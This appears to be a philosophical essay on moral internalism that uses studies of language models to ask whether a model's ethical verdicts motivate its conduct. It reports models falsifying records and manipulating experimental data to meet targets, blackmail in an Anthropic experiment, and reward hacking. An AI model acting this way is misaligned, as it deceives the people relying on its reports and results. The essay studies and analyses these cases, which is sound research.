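| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80 | 35 | 31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 49 | 46 |

The twelve models committed 298 violations in total, and the model responsible condemned 247 of them (83%). Grok 4.20 did something it later judged unethical in 59% of all its runs. Li and colleagues call this "deliberative misalignment" and conclude that models can often recognise a violation without reliably acting on that recognition.

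Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, and the rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest rises were in Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and in GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%. This counts against any simple expectation that models will behave better as they become more capable, though the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of changes in how companies train their models.

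The model condemned the act afterward, when it had a grading scale and no target to meet. Minimax-M2.7 may have believed its own story about data entry errors while it was changing the records. Li and colleagues also suggest that pressure to meet a target can stop a model from recalling the relevant rule. In both cases the model would resemble the factory AI that skips its moral check when time is short, which every version of internalism allows. This explanation fits the blackmailing models in Anthropic's experiment less well, since some of them wrote down their moral judgment before they acted. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines its choice.

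### What the versions can make of such a run

If a model judges that falsifying records is unethical while falsifying them, or at least shows every sign of judging so, internalists can describe the case in several ways.

| Description | What it claims about the model | Which internalists can give it |
|---|---|---|
| No genuine judgement | It classifies the act as unethical but doesn't judge it wrong | All of them |
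| Weak motivation, outweighed | It judges the act wrong and is somewhat moved, but the target moves it more | All of them |
| Malfunction | It judges the act wrong, and a fault stops the judgement from moving it | Defeasible internalists |
| Irrationality | It judges the act wrong and fails to want what it believes it has reason to do | Rationality-conditional internalists |
| Borrowed judgement | It judges the act wrong, unmoved, as part of a practice in which people's judgements do motivate | Community-based internalists |

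An externalist can add that the model judges the act wrong, isn't moved, and has nothing the matter with it.

One result from Li and colleagues favours weak motivation for at least some models. Two of their scenarios call for nearly the same actions, checking experimental data against a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs, while those preparing a renewal application for a research grant did so in only 4.5%. If these models cared only about hitting the threshold, we would expect them to cheat about equally often in both scenarios. Something held them back when public money was involved. It might have been a moral consideration that the journal scenario made less vivid. It might also have been a learned caution around official forms, which, like the landlord's fear of a lawsuit, would not be moral motivation.

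Li and colleagues asked the models whether what they had done was unethical. A model could answer yes and still satisfy the enkratic requirement if it believed that it ought, all things considered, to meet the target. To show that a model was irrational, the researchers would also have needed to ask what it thought it ought to do overall, preferably before it acted.

### Whether the models are otherwise coherent

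An internalist who attributes a model's indifference to irrationality would want evidence that the model is irrational in other ways too. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large language models have surprisingly coherent preferences. As Lazar describes the method, they made models choose repeatedly between pairs of fairly arbitrary statements. The choices obeyed the basic axioms of rationality closely enough for a utility function to represent them, and this was clearer in larger models. If they are right, incoherent preferences can't generally explain why a capable model does something it condemns.

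Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury put this to a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, with each version offering more of whatever makes the statement worth choosing. The versions might run from saving one person's sight to saving seven people's. Each model had to choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, which makes 420,000 choices per model.

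If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose higher rungs at least as often as lower ones. Suppose it chooses saving three people's sight over a new museum in 14 of 20 choices, but chooses saving four people's sight over the museum in only 11. Its choices are then incoherent, even though it would rank saving four above saving three if asked directly. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while GLM 4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, scored 10%. The models could rank the rungs correctly, since their direct comparisons matched the order about 97% of the time.

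The models seemed most coherent about matters close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that this training strengthens one character among the many a model has learned to imitate, and that unfamiliar questions bring back the others. He hasn't tested this yet. If he is right, when a model condemns fraud while grading a run but commits fraud while pursuing a target, its verdict and its conduct might belong to different characters rather than to one inconsistent set of attitudes. We would then have to decide which character the verdict was supposed to motivate.

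Neither study shows how well models plan, because both concern choices between statements, and Lazar warns against expecting models to act on such choices in the real world. In Li's experiments, which are more informative about planning, Minimax-M2.7 found the gap between the target and the honest result, identified the records responsible and changed them in a single operation. This plan would have met the model's target, whereas a psychopath who attacks a shopkeeper over some beer is planning badly.

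Emergent misalignment is a weaker case. Wang and colleagues found that models became both more harmful and less coherent as reinforcement learning went on, and Domingues and colleagues argue that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some of those models may therefore have more in common with the brain-injured patients than with the unmoved AI.

### Varying the cost

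In 2023, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to find out what motivates an agent without asking it. Their paper, *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, begins with someone who volunteers for a charity, perhaps to help people and perhaps to impress a date. If the volunteer goes home when the date moves to another shift, the motive was to impress the date. The researchers adapted the idea from animal experiments in which psychologists measure how hard a rat will work for food before it gives up.

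Their version is a simple computer game. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and eat all of it. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees, so it often needs the tall agent to pick fruit and drop it. Mao and colleagues then placed a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent loses by going over to help. They trained three tall agents with this reward:

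> reward = own fruit − β × max(own recent total − short agent's recent total, 0)

The number β sets how much the agent loses by being better off than its partner. An agent that is 4 points ahead loses 3 points if β = 0.75 and 1 point if β = 0.25.

As the desert grew, the agent with β = 0.75 continued to help the most, the one with β = 0.5 helped less, and the one with β = 0.25 stopped helping. The method detected a difference that the researchers had built in, which it should be able to do before anyone tries it on a system whose motives are unknown.

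Mao and colleagues didn't conclude that the first agent was more moral. An agent might keep helping because it is bad at adjusting to *any* cost. To rule that out, they would have had to show that it did respond to rising costs when nothing moral was at stake, and they hadn't run that test. They doubted that their agents would behave differently even if the short agent weren't there. (The reward isn't quite concern for the other agent, either. An agent can also close the gap by eating less itself.)

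The factory example shows why both halves of the test matter. We can increase plan A's advantage in output from zero and compare the plan that poisons the town with one that only breaks a rule about the colour of the crates.

| AI | Accepts poisoning the town for | Accepts the wrong crates for |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | any gain | any gain |
| *w* = 20 | more than 19.8 units | any gain |
| Sticks to every rule, up to a point | more than 20 units | more than 20 units |
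| *w* = 0, with a fine of 15 for poisoning | more than 15 units | any gain |

The crates expose the third AI, which is only stubborn. But the fourth still looks much like the second until someone abolishes the fine.

Later work has taken up parts of this. In 2026, *Nature* published a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models by Julia Haas, one of the 2023 researchers, and a larger group. Lazar's ladders vary the size of a consideration step by step, but only in choices between statements. Li's scenarios test conduct under pressure, but the two levels of pressure differ in wording, not in how much the model must give up to act well. None of these studies gradually increases what a language model must give up to be honest and then does the same for a morally neutral rule. It wouldn't be hard to do this with the clinical trial. The honest result could fall short of the target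 by one patient, then five, then twenty, and a parallel scenario could make the model choose between the target and a rule about file names.

### Measurements that would separate the descriptions

Such an experiment could show whether a model has any moral motivation that other motives could outweigh. The most sensitive version would offer two equally effective ways to reach the target, only one of which involves falsifying records, as with the two factory plans of equal output. A model that had no moral motive and chose at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding the falsified records 20 times in a row. A model that did avoid them every time might still be acting from a trained habit of looking respectable, so researchers would also have to vary the moral facts. For example, they could make the altered records real in some trials and dummy data in others, and check whether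 the model's choices changed accordingly.

If the model did choose at random, that would rule out weak motivation. The remaining descriptions all predict the same answers and the same falsified records, so behaviour alone wouldn't show which is correct. For example, a malfunctioning model may differ from one that never had any moral motivation only in its history.

Some of this can be measured in other ways. Researchers could look for the internal state that carries the model's verdict, check whether it is active while the model is falsifying the records, and strengthen it to see whether the conduct changes. If the state isn't active, the model has overlooked the wrongness. If it is active and strengthening it makes no difference, the verdict describes the conduct without guiding it, like the detective's list. In a preliminary analysis of a related pair of states, Weckauff and colleagues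 found that the internal direction for harmful behaviour was almost independent of the one for the model's assessment of itself. That would explain how a model can act badly and call itself aligned, but a self-assessment isn't a judgement that a particular act is wrong.

Training records would help with the question of malfunction, because they could show whether the model's verdicts ever guided its conduct and how later training changed that connection. They might also show that later training had hidden a problem rather than fixed it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but misaligned answers became more frequent again when the prompt contained a cue about coding. Anyone who tested only the standard questions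 would have credited the model with a moral motivation that a coding cue could undermine.

Engineers can also build the connection on purpose, as Kolář (2026) tried to do in *Emergent Alignment*. During training, he had a frozen copy of the model judge the ethics of the model's outputs, and he used its verdicts to steer the training away from unethical ones. He reports that asking the frozen copy a single general question was enough to push the model towards ethical behaviour, even while it was learning to hack code. This resembles the monitor that could raise the factory AI's *w* whenever the AI's choices conflicted with its beliefs about its reasons. The frozen copy could already judge the outputs, but Kolář had to add a training step for its verdicts to affect the model's behaviour.
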